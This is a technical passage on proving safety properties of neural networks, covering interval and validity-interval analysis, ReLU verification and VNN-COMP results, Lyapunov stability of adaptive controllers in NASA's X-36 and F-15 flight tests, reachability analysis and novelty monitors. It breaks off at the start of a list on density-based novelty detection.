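The simplest sound method for a network with continuous inputs is interval analysis, which calculates guaranteed limits on the output from limits on the inputs. To add two intervals, it adds the two lower ends and the two upper ends separately. To subtract an interval, it reverses the signs of the ends, swaps them, and then adds. Because tanh is an increasing function, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the exact range of its outputs over that interval.

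In the example network, x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 1]. The calculation goes as follows:

- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so the first hidden unit lies in [0, 0.964].
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the second hidden unit lies in [−0.762, 0.762].
- y is the first unit minus the second, so it lies in [0 − 0.762, 0.964 + 0.762] = [−0.762, 1.726].

The true range of y is [0, 1.523]. The calculated limits are correct but too wide to prove that y stays above −0.1.

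Both hidden intervals are exact, so the error must come from the subtraction. For y to reach −0.762, the first unit would have to be 0 while the second is 0.762. The first is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 0.762 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so no input can produce both values. Interval analysis still allows this combination because it does not account for the two units sharing their inputs.

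Smaller regions reduce the error, because the units then have less room to vary. Suppose the assessor cuts the square into 100 boxes of side 0.1. In the box whose lower left corner is (a, b), the lower limit on y is

tanh(a + b) − tanh(a − b + 0.1)

The worst case is the box at (0, 0), where the limit is −tanh(0.1) ≈ −0.0997. This is just above −0.1, so the 100 calculations prove the requirement for every point in the square. Because the margin is so small, the program should round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding errors cannot produce a false proof. Unlike the earlier proof based on a test grid, this one needs no separate limit on the slope.

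Most of these boxes are unnecessary. The formula does not include a box's height, because the lowest value of x₁ + x₂ and the highest value of x₁ − x₂ both occur at the box's bottom edge. Ten strips of width 0.1, each the full height of the square, give the same result. Choosing which input to split can therefore save a lot of work, but in the worst case the number of boxes grows as fast as the number of points in a test grid.

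This method cannot prove some true requirements, however many boxes the assessor uses. In this network, for example, y is never below 0, but every box that touches the edge x₂ = 0 has a lower limit of tanh(a) − tanh(a + w), where w is the box's width, and this is always slightly negative.

Researchers also used interval analysis to extract rules that are guaranteed to match the network. Corbett-Clark describes work by Filer and Austin, who searched for boxes of inputs that belong entirely to one class. With only two inputs, they needed 947 boxes to classify 88% of the data correctly, while the network classified 96% correctly. In 2003 Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez, in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, combined interval analysis with network inversion. They grew a single point into a box whose outputs all belonged to one class. They covered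 the whole input space of some simple networks with 64 boxes, but on one artificial problem with six inputs or fewer, an average of 47,000 boxes covered only 81%. They acknowledged that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun had already found a better way to use intervals. He described it in a report in 1993 and then in a shorter conference paper, *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. His method, validity interval analysis, starts by assuming that the network can violate the requirement and looks for a contradiction:

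1. Give every unit an interval. The inputs get the region to be checked, the output gets the forbidden values, and each hidden unit gets its full range.
2. Take one layer of weights. Convert the interval of each unit after it into limits on that unit's weighted sum, by running the activation function backwards. These limits are linear inequalities in the values of the units before the layer.
3. Forward phase: find the smallest and largest weighted sum that each later unit can have under all these inequalities, and narrow its interval if possible.
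4. Backward phase: find the smallest and largest value that each earlier unit can have, and narrow its interval in the same way.
5. Repeat for every layer until an interval becomes empty or nothing changes.

Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a weighted sum under linear inequalities, gives the smallest and largest values. If the interval is empty, no input in the region can produce a forbidden output, which proves the requirement.

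In the example network, an output y is forbidden if y ≤ −0.1. The output is y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the values of the hidden units, so a forbidden output requires h₁ to be at least 0.1 below h₂. Since h₂ is at most 0.762, h₁ must be at most 0.662. Since h₁ is at least 0, h₂ must be at least 0.1.

The method then turns to the input layer. Because x₂ cannot be negative, x₁ + x₂ is never less than x₁ − x₂, so h₁ is never less than h₂. Linear programming takes this into account and finds that h₁ must be at least 0.1 and h₂ at most 0.662. Each further pass removes another 0.1 from both ends:

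| Pass | Interval for h₁ | Interval for h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0.964] | [−0.762, 0.762] |
| 1 | [0.1, 0.662] | [0.1, 0.662] |
| 2 | [0.2, 0.562] | [0.2, 0.562] |
| 3 | [0.3, 0.462] | [0.3, 0.462] |
| 4 | empty | empty |

On the fourth pass, h₁ would have to be at most 0.362 and h₂ at least 0.4, which no permitted input can achieve. This proves the requirement for the whole square without splitting it. With a stricter limit of −0.001 instead of −0.1, each pass removes only 0.001 from each end, and the proof takes 381 passes.

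### Thrun's robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a model of a Mitsubishi robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. He trained a network with five hidden units on 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. A set of angles was safe if it put the tip at or above the height of the table.

To find rules, he picked a random set of angles and enlarged it step by step into a box. At each step, he used validity interval analysis to check that the network still gave the whole box the same class. Whenever he found angles that no earlier box covered, he started a new box from them. One resulting rule was that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, whatever the angles of the other three. This rule covered 17.1% of all possible angles.

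| Rules extracted | Share of joint angles covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough on average to cover more than half of the angles, which does not fit these figures.

The first rules covered large regions far from the table, and later rules covered smaller regions closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. This boundary is curved, so no finite number of boxes can cover everything up to it. Thrun's 10,000 rules left out 15.6% of the angles, mostly near the boundary, where an assessor would most want an answer.

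The rules are also statements about the network's predictions. If the network predicts that the tip is a centimetre higher than it really is, the method can correctly prove that the network classifies a position as safe even though the arm would hit the table. To use the rules in a safety argument, an assessor would have to add a margin for the network's error and provide evidence that the margin was large enough.

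### Why the method can miss true properties

Validity interval analysis is sound because it discards only values that are inconsistent with the other intervals. But it is incomplete, because the intervals may be consistent with each other even when no input produces values within all of them.

One example is a small network with one input x between −1 and 1 and four hidden units that all compute tanh(x). The output weights are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the output is always 0. An assessor wants to prove that it never reaches 0.1.

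Each hidden unit has the interval [−0.762, 0.762]. If the first unit is at −0.762, the other three can still bring the output up to 1.524 when each is free to take any value in its interval. The method therefore cannot discard −0.762, or any other value in the interval, and it stops on the first pass without a proof. Thrun attributed this to treating each layer separately. The linear program for the output layer leaves out the fact that the four units share an input.

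Splitting the input range solves the problem here. The method can prove the property once tanh varies by less than 0.1 within each piece, and 16 pieces are enough for that. In a network with many inputs, the number of pieces can again become too large.

A failed proof therefore leaves open whether the network is safe. As Corbett-Clark puts it in terms of rules, the method rejects every rule that the network violates but may also reject rules that the network obeys. An assessor who gets no proof can split the region further or search for an actual violation.

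Thrun mentioned speed as another limitation, since each pass requires many runs of linear programming. He also doubted that compact rules could describe every network accurately, and wrote that networks are "their own best description". This matters less for verification, because an assessor can use Thrun's method to check a single requirement without describing the rest of the network.

### How hard the problem is in general

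Several theoretical results limit what any method can do, but they concern different problems.

Golea showed in 1996 that finding the shortest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained feed-forward network is intractable in the worst case. This result does not rule out checking one particular requirement, or finding rules that are approximate or longer than necessary.

In the first half of the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag showed that recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back, can carry out any computation that a computer program can. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so none can decide whether an arbitrary recurrent network will ever produce a given output. The result assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited running time. It does not apply to feed-forward networks, or to recurrent networks that run for a fixed number of steps, since an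 assessor can treat each step as another layer.

The most relevant result for feed-forward networks came later and concerns networks of ReLUs, the units that had become standard by the 2010s. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of such a network is NP-complete. The problem is therefore NP-hard, like many of the control problems in the previous section, although a counterexample is easy to check once found.

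The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the standard puzzle, known as 3-SAT, each clause has three parts, such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(q − p − r)

outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up these outputs over all the clauses, and a total of 0 means that the puzzle is solved. To rule out values between 0 and 1, a second output adds up

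ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1)

over all the variables. This expression is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Proving that both outputs are never 0 together is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include networks built in a similar way, because the correct answers are known in advance and can expose faulty verification programs.

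NP-completeness describes the worst case. A network trained to read a fuel gauge is unlikely to encode a difficult logic problem, and programs that solve such problems often succeed on very large ones. But NP-completeness does mean that an assessor cannot expect one method to work quickly on every network.

### From small networks to ReLU solvers

In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella verified networks of smooth, S-shaped units by replacing each curve with a series of small intervals and giving the simplified network to an automatic solver. If the solver reported a violation, they ran the real network on that input. If the real network did not show the violation, they made the intervals finer and tried again. Their networks had only a handful of hidden units.

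ReLU networks made exact answers easier to reach. Once an assessor knows which units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and one linear program can determine whether the property holds. However, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases may have to consider every on-off pattern, and the number of patterns doubles with each added unit.

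Reluplex postpones these choices. It assigns a value to every variable, even if some values violate the constraints, and then repairs them. According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), it first makes the values satisfy all the linear constraints. It then picks a ReLU whose output does not match its input and corrects it, which may break a linear constraint and require another round. Where necessary, it splits the problem into one case with the ReLU on and one with it off. If all the constraints hold at the same time, the values form a counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property is true.

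This was enough to check properties of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Katz and colleagues described these as ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could handle. Checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished.

The leading programs today are closer to interval analysis, but they keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Instead of two fixed numbers, each unit gets two straight lines, one that is never above its output and one that is never below it. In the example network, for instance,

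tanh(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0.482(x₁ + x₂)

tanh(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.482(x₁ − x₂) + 0.283

for all permitted inputs. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

y ≥ 0.964x₂ − 0.283

The x₁ terms cancel, which fixed intervals do not allow. Since x₂ is at least 0, y is at least −0.283. This bound is much tighter than the −0.762 from interval analysis, but it still does not prove the property.

The program therefore splits the region and calculates new lines for each part, a strategy called branch and bound. Four squares of side 0.5 are enough here, with a worst lower limit of about −0.081. Thrun had described the same kind of search, in which smaller boxes replace any box for which the method cannot prove the property. Modern programs can also split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off, which is more practical for images because they have thousands of inputs, too many to split. A ReLU needs no split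 if the limits already show that its weighted sum is always positive or always negative, so tighter limits also reduce the number of cases.

### What verification programs can prove now

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives verification programs a network, a property and a time limit. The program must prove the property or produce a counterexample. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular sets of tasks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Ladner and colleagues list 13 programs and 24 regular sets for 2026.

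α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, or 94%. The table shows its results on four of the sets.

| Set of tasks | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
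| Images, fully connected networks | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Images, convolutional networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The ACAS Xu tasks had once taken up to several days each, but three programs now solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

The Collins Aerospace networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts are probably the most encouraging case for an assessor. They take a series of sensor measurements as input. Some of the properties require the prediction to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs are within given ranges. Others require it to stay stable under small disturbances, or to move in the right direction when certain inputs change. An engineer in the 1990s could have written similar requirements, but nobody could have proved them for a network with hundreds of inputs.

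The properties proved for image networks are much narrower. Most state that the network's answer will stay the same if each pixel changes by a tiny amount, so they rule out adversarial examples only around one particular image. In one set of properties, each of 3,072 colour values may move up or down by 1/255 of its range. A proof for one image then covers at most one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the possible inputs, and does not show how the network will classify the next photograph.

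Comparing networks by size can be misleading. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The collision avoidance networks are about 10,000 times smaller, and their properties cover whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0%, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 would not alter the answer. Across six networks trained in this way, 5% of 60,000 tasks remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The competition included 60 tasks from these networks, chosen to favour difficult ones, and α,β-CROWN left 22 undecided.

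Most larger modern designs are still too difficult to verify. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two transformers, a type of network common in language and image processing, but limited them to two and three layers because transformers are hard to verify. Both classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For an object detector, the team replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

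An assessor also has to trust the verification program. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed program and one for the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another program, SobolBox, reports a property as true if an extensive search finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", and the program gave two wrong answers on a set of 21 tasks.

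Many of the methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the installed network rounds after every operation, so a property proved by a very small margin may fail once the network is installed. In the long term, the organisers want to require each program to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For certification this could matter as much as handling larger networks, because the assessor would then have to trust only the checker.

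Even a perfect verifier can prove only the partial requirements that developers can write down. Most of the properties in the competition also concern a single calculation by the network. But a controller's output affects its next input, so an assessor may have to show that thousands of individually acceptable outputs do not together make the system unstable.

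## Proving that a control loop containing a network is stable

Suppose a controller corrects a position error x once a second by adding an output u, so that the next error is x + u. With u = −0.5x, the error halves every second. With u = −2.1x, the controller overshoots, and an error of 1 becomes −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.33. If both controllers limit their output to between −3 and 3, the error under the second one eventually alternates between about 1.46 and −1.54 forever.

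Interval analysis would prove that both controllers' outputs stay within their limits. Both controllers also always push in the right direction, but only the first brings the machine to rest. The assessor therefore has to analyse the controller and the machine together, as a closed loop, over an unlimited number of steps.

### Lyapunov functions

A ball rolling in a bowl with friction loses energy until it lies still at the bottom. An engineer can predict this without calculating the ball's path. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov extended the idea to systems that have no obvious energy. He replaced energy with any function V of the system's state (the list of variables, such as position and speed, that determine what happens next) that meets two conditions:

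- V is zero at the desired state and positive at every other state.
- V decreases along every possible motion, except at the desired state itself.

To guarantee a return from any starting state, V must also grow without limit as the state moves away from equilibrium. An example is the system x′ = −2x, where x′ is the rate of change of x. Choosing V = x²/2 gives V′ = x·x′ = −2x². This is negative unless x is zero, so x always returns to zero.

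Often V decreases only within some region. The engineer then looks for a value c such that all states with V ≤ c lie inside that region. A system that starts in one of those states can never leave the set, because V would have to rise above c. An ordinary box of permitted states does not have this property. If position and speed may each be between −1 and 1, a machine at position 1 that is still moving outwards is inside the box but about to leave it.

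There is no general method for finding V. Control engineers of the 1990s usually avoided the search by choosing V first and then designing the controller and its learning rule to make V decrease.

### A bound on the tracking error

*Gaussian networks for direct adaptive control* (Sanner and Slotine, 1992) proves stability for control loops containing RBF networks. *Multilayer neural-net robot controller with guaranteed tracking performance* (Lewis, Yesildirek and Liu, 1996) proves it for an MLP that controls a robot arm and needs no training before use. Both papers prove that the tracking error, the difference between the actual and the intended motion, ends up within a bound.

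The argument is easiest to follow with one state variable. Let x be the tracking error, and suppose

x′ = f(x) + u

where f is an unknown force, such as friction. A network supplies an estimate f̂ of that force, and the controller applies u = −f̂(x) − kx. The estimate cancels most of the force, which leaves

x′ = −kx + e

where e is the network's approximation error. If |e| never exceeds ε, then for V = x²/2

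V′ = −kx² + xe ≤ −|x| (k|x| − ε)

This is negative whenever |x| is greater than ε/k. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, V decreases until the tracking error is within 0.05. An error that starts at 1 is at most 0.067 after two seconds and 0.052 after three.

An adaptive network also changes its weights, so V has to include them. Take a network with a single RBF unit φ(x) and one weight w, and let d be the difference between the best possible weight and the current one. The tracking error then follows x′ = −kx + dφ(x) + e, where e is the error that would remain even with the best weight. With

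V = x²/2 + d²/2g

and the learning rule w′ = g x φ(x), where g sets the speed of learning, the terms containing d cancel. V′ is again −kx² + xe, although nobody knows d. The learning rule was chosen to produce this cancellation.

While |x| is below 0.05, V may still rise, and the weight can drift further from its best value. Sanner and Slotine stop the learning whenever the tracking error is this small, which creates a dead zone. Lewis and colleagues add a term to the learning rule that pulls the weights back towards zero. A later textbook by Lewis, Jagannathan and Yesildirek (1999) presents such a term as a way to remove the need for persistent excitation, which means that the inputs keep varying enough for the network to learn from them.

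The bound limits only the final error, and the error can be much larger before then. If the loop with the dead zone starts at x = 0 with a weight error of 1 and g = 10, the tracking error can reach at most 0.05 + 1/√10 ≈ 0.37, because V cannot rise. If a fault in the machine raises the weight error to 4, the limit becomes 1.31, which is 26 times the final bound of 0.05. For an aircraft that has just lost a control surface, the error in the first few seconds may matter more than the final error.

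The weights also do not have to reach their correct values. An aircraft in steady flight produces small errors whatever its network's weights are, so the network may learn little until the next manoeuvre.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a known bound ε on the approximation error. If ε is really 0.5, the tracking error in the example can settle at 0.25 instead of 0.05. The dead zone is then also too small, so the network keeps learning from errors that no choice of weights could remove. Zakrzewski's grid method could establish ε for the installed network, but only if engineers had a trusted reference to compare it against. They use adaptive networks mainly when they have no such reference, as with a damaged aircraft whose aerodynamics nobody has measured.

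The state must also stay in the region where the bound ε holds. Suppose the unknown force is x³, and an RBF network matches it to within 0.1 as long as |x| is at most 2. Inside this region the error settles within 0.05. If a gust pushes x to 3, where the output of the RBF units is almost zero, then x′ ≈ −6 + 27 = 21, and the error grows without bound. Sanner and Slotine handled this by switching to a conventional controller outside the network's region. That controller needs its own bound on the unknown force, but a much cruder one is enough.

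The proof also assumes that the machine receives whatever u the controller calculates, but real actuators saturate. For example, an unstable machine with x′ = x + u becomes stable under a controller with u = −3x, because together they give x′ = −2x. If the actuator cannot deliver more than 1 in either direction, then at x = 1.1 the largest possible correction, u = −1, gives x′ = 0.1, and the error grows faster and faster. An adaptive network makes this worse if it keeps changing its weights in response to an error that remains because of the actuator's limit. The simulations in an adaptive flight control study published by the FAA cover control saturation separately from control failure.

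Finally, the proof depends on the model of the machine. If damage reverses the effect of a control, for example, the controller's corrections increase the error. A more common fault in a model is a missing delay. If the loop responds to x only after τ seconds, so that x′(t) = −k x(t − τ), it is stable only when kτ is below π/2. With k = 2, it is stable for delays up to about 0.78 seconds. An engineer might raise k to 20 to reduce the final error from 0.05 to 0.005, but this would lower the limit to about 0.078 seconds. If the actual delay were 0.1 seconds, the machine's oscillations would keep growing, although the theorem, applied to the model without the delay, still guarantees the smaller error.

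### Matrix inequalities for fixed networks

If the weights are fixed, an assessor can look for V after training. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor, of the Catholic University of Leuven, developed a systematic way to do this in their 1996 book *Artificial Neural Networks for Modelling and Control of Non-Linear Systems*. In their setting, the controller and the model of the machine can both be neural networks, in which case the whole loop is a chain of weight matrices and tanh units.

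Their main step was to write tanh(z) as γz, where γ depends on z but always lies between 0 and 1. Each unit then acts as an adjustable gain that never enlarges its input. The simplest loop of this kind is

next x = tanh(Wx)

where x is a list of state variables and W a matrix of weights. For two variables, the assessor tries V = p₁x₁² + p₂x₂² with positive p₁ and p₂. Since tanh can only shrink each term, it is enough to show that multiplying by W reduces V. In matrix form, WᵀPW − P has to be negative definite, where P is the diagonal matrix of p₁ and p₂. This means that xᵀ(WᵀPW − P)x is below zero for every x except zero. The condition is called a linear matrix inequality because the unknowns p₁ and p₂ appear in it only linearly, and by the mid-1990s standard programs could solve such inequalities efficiently.

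For example, let the rows of W be (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). With p₁ = p₂ = 1 the test fails, because W turns the state (0, 1) into (2, 0.5) and raises V from 1 to 4.25. With p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 25, V falls by at least 45% at every step from every state, so the loop is stable.

The method can also fail on a stable loop. Suppose the rows of W are (1.2, −1) and (1, −0.8). The two weighted sums always differ by 0.2(x₁ − x₂), and tanh never increases a difference, so the gap between x₁ and x₂ shrinks to at most a fifth of its size at every step. The first sum equals 0.2x₁ + (x₁ − x₂), so x₁ also converges to zero. But no p₁ and p₂ satisfy the inequality, because a proof that works for every γ between 0 and 1 must cover the case where the first unit has γ = 1 and the second has γ = 0, and x₁ would then grow by 20% a step.

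Real tanh units cannot behave like that here, because their two sums soon become nearly equal, and so do their gains. The inequality leaves out this relationship, much as interval analysis ignores the fact that two hidden units share their inputs. With more layers, it leaves out more such relationships. Suykens and his colleagues therefore also used the conditions during training, to guide the weights towards values for which the proof would succeed. Such a proof still applies only to the model of the machine, which may itself be a network fitted to data.

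In *Towards Developing Verifiable Neural Network Controller* (1996), Wen, Callahan and Napolitano, who had flight control in mind, argued that verification should be part of developing a neural controller. A year later they described work on tools that would show designers the regions in which a loop stays stable and bounded, as standard plots do for conventional controllers. This was more a research plan than a finished method. The idea was sensible, since three of the four assumptions above concern the region in which a guarantee holds or the size of an error within it.

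### Flight tests on the X-36 and the F-15

The X-36 was a small, tailless, remotely piloted research aircraft that first flew on 17 May 1997, according to NASA. After its main programme of 31 flights, the US Air Force Research Laboratory hired Boeing to test software called RESTORE on it. The software's neural network was meant to compensate in flight for damaged or faulty flaps, ailerons and rudders. RESTORE flew twice, in December 1998, and NASA says these flights proved the approach viable. They showed that the software could work outside a simulator, but two successful trials rule out, with 99% confidence, only a failure probability above 90%.

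NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flew on a heavily modified F-15 with a pilot on board. Its first network had fixed weights and stored 26 coefficients that describe how the aircraft responds to its controls. A conventional program used these coefficients to calculate the control gains. Tech Briefs reports that the network's outputs were at first only recorded. In later flights the controller used them, and the pilot could switch quickly back to the normal system. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft made 15 flights in four weeks, ending on 23 April 1999, at altitudes from 16,000 to 34,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. NASA said the system worked extremely well but overshot slightly in pitch, and some pilots found it "a bit sloppy".

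*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) lists the engineers' requirements for this network. The largest error in any coefficient had to stay below about 15% of that coefficient's range, and the average error below 5%. The software clipped each input to the range covered in training. Before flight, at two flight conditions, the engineers were to vary all eight inputs in small steps, for instance the angle of attack by up to 2° and the altitude by up to 500 feet. They were also to double and halve three of the most important coefficients. In every case the aircraft had to remain pleasant to fly and keep its required stability margins.

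Doubling and halving coefficients directly tests whether the loop tolerates the network's errors, but it may not cover all the errors the network is permitted. If a coefficient ranges from 0 to 10 and equals 1 at some flight condition, the permitted error of 15% of the range is 1.5, or 150% of the true value. Doubling the coefficient tests an increase of only 100%.

The 15% limit was also a test result, not a proven ε. A proof was possible because each part of the network had only three to five inputs, the correct values came from an existing database, and the test points lay between the training points. With a limit on the slopes, as in Zakrzewski's method, similar tests on a fine enough grid could have guaranteed the maximum error relative to the database. But the database came from wind tunnel measurements, which may differ from the real aircraft's behavior in flight.

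### Learning in flight

The next step was a network that learned during flight. One version compared the stored coefficients with values estimated from the aircraft's actual response. According to Phelan, its learning network kept a long-term memory of the differences and could grow by adding units. The system that NASA tested with simulated failures in 2006 adjusted its weights 80 times a second to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and the response the pilot should have felt, without a model of what had gone wrong.

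Larson, Burken and colleagues report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that this second system came with a Lyapunov proof that its tracking error and weights would stay bounded. It used both remedies from the theorems, a dead zone and a term that restrained the weights. But the engineers set the dead zone to 120% of the errors they saw when flying moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, rather than deriving its size from a proven ε. They stored the gains and limits in files that the team could change without recompiling the program. This was convenient for research, but changing a gain can change the bound that the proof gives.

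Before the flights, engineers wrote a test for every formal requirement. A test conductor and a witness judged whether each test passed. The team compared the software with the flight hardware, flew it in a piloted simulator, inserted faults and checked the loads on the structure. It left some minor discrepancies uncorrected.

The engineers most feared a sudden, full command from the network in the wrong direction, because the network ran on a single processor without a backup. A monitor was supposed to disconnect the network if the aircraft exceeded set limits. In simulation it did so at 6 g, but the aircraft was already rotating, and the acceleration kept rising to about 10.5 g. In the roll axis the monitor never triggered. Like the box of positions and speeds, the limits failed because they ignored which way the aircraft was moving. The engineers therefore added a second monitor, called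 a floating limiter, to the flight control software, and it kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

In the 2006 flights, the software froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. Without adaptation, pulling the stick produced more roll than pitch. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) found that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but in roll it led to a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other.

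The Lyapunov proof did not rule this out. It treats the pilot's commands as given, but a pilot reacts to the aircraft and is therefore part of the loop. A bounded tracking error also allows a bounded oscillation, even one that makes the aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly.

The frozen stabilator also made saturation more likely during large manoeuvres such as full-stick rolls, because the other surfaces had to move closer to their limits to keep the aircraft in balance. The failures that an adaptive controller is meant to handle therefore tend to undermine one of the assumptions behind its stability proof.

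In a separate test, the software abruptly made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that adaptation improved the stability margins, but the weights kept changing as the pilot continued to manoeuvre. The theorems allow this, since they bound the weights but do not require them to settle.

### What NASA found missing

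Mackall and colleagues wrote their guide between the two sets of flights. They concentrated on networks with fixed weights and found no standard methods of verification and validation even for these. They offered only limited advice on networks that learn in flight and left the rest to ongoing research. For such networks, they called on engineers to verify that a stability proof was appropriate and properly used.

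The guide lists properties of a Lyapunov function that engineers can check. The function must be smooth, zero at the desired state and positive elsewhere, and it must grow without limit as the distance from that state increases. It must also decrease at every step except at the desired state. None of these checks covers saturation, delays or the region where the network is accurate. The requirement that the function decrease at every step is also too strict for most neural controllers. In the scalar example, V can rise whenever |x| is below 0.05, so an engineer who applied the list literally would reject a loop that the theorem shows to be well behaved.

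*Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a later NASA paper by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, still treated the procedures for certifying learning flight controllers as yet to be developed. The F-15 flights could go ahead without them because the aircraft was experimental, flew within a restricted range of conditions and had a conventional control system to return to.

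### Learned Lyapunov functions

Engineers no longer have to guess a simple formula for V. They can train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function:

1. Train the controller and V together on sample states, penalising any state at which V fails to decrease.
2. Ask a verification program to find a state in the chosen region that breaks one of Lyapunov's conditions.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and repeat.
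4. If it proves that none exists, the function is a valid certificate for the loop.

Engineers often verify stability with the same programs that prove limits on a network's output. They can combine the controller, the model of the machine and V into one function, and the program proves that this function stays below zero. α,β-CROWN, for example, can now check Lyapunov conditions this way. Very close to the desired state, V barely decreases, so even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof. Engineers commonly leave out a small neighbourhood around that state and prove that the system ends up inside it.

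This approach removes two assumptions of the 1990s methods. The proof uses the actual network, so it needs no separate ε for a controller with fixed weights. Saturation is easy to include, because clipping is a simple operation that the program can bound. The certificate also gives the region explicitly, as the states with V ≤ c. The model of the machine is still an assumption, and it has to be written as equations the program can handle.

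Most published certificates for complete nonlinear loops still cover small systems, with between two and six state variables. A pendulum has two, and a drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six.

### Calculating the reachable states

Reachability analysis avoids the search for V. It starts from a set of possible states and calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the system is safe over those steps. If a later set fits entirely inside an earlier one, the safety result can hold for all later steps too.

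The difficulty is that small overestimates accumulate. Consider the loop

next x = x − 0.5 tanh(x)

with x between 0.9 and 1.1. The true range after one step is 0.542 to 0.700, which is narrower than before. Plain interval analysis treats x and tanh(x) as unrelated and gives 0.500 to 0.742, which is wider. Near zero, the true range halves at every step, while the calculated one grows by half. After 20 steps it would be more than 3,000 times as wide as at the start. Modern tools keep track of how the controller's output depends on the state, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

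Fast controllers are hard to verify because they take many steps. The F-15's fixed network ran about 40 times a second, so ten seconds of flight would take 400 steps. One test problem is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway using camera images. Earlier work assumed that its controller acted once a second. Researchers who removed this assumption found that existing tools worked poorly at high frequencies, so they analysed a controller that acts continuously. They could verify part of the range of starting positions, but some calculations remained too hard for the leading programs.

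Sensors with many readings also make verification harder. In *Case Study* (2020), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues tried to verify a small racing car whose network steers using laser measurements of the distance to the walls. They noted that earlier methods had been tested only on systems with few variables or simple surroundings. They could handle about 40 laser rays, while a typical scanner of this kind produces 1,081.

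Tool developers compare their programs each year in the ARCH competition, which has a category for loops with neural controllers. In recent rounds, the largest standard problems have had 12 state variables, enough to describe the position, orientation, velocity and rotation of a quadrotor or an aircraft. The networks in these problems have fixed weights, but in an adaptive loop every weight is another state variable. The three learning networks on the F-15 were small even by the standards of the 1990s, with 23 weights in total. With the 12 variables for the aircraft's motion, the system has at least 35 variables.

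## Detecting unreliable outputs in operation

A monitor and a conventional control system protected the F-15 against mistakes by its learning networks. Other systems can use the same arrangement. A monitor runs alongside the network, and if it finds a sign that the output may be wrong, a person or a simpler program takes over. The network then doesn't have to be right on every input, but the monitor has to catch dangerous mistakes in time, and the person or program that takes over has to be able to handle the situation.

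### Novelty detection

An obvious warning sign is an input unlike anything in the training data. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop investigated how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the output. A range check on each input would miss holes in the training data, so Nabney and colleagues count any region with little data as extrapolation, even if data surrounds it. The monitor measures the density of the training data instead:

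1. Take the training inputs x₁ to x_N, without their targets.
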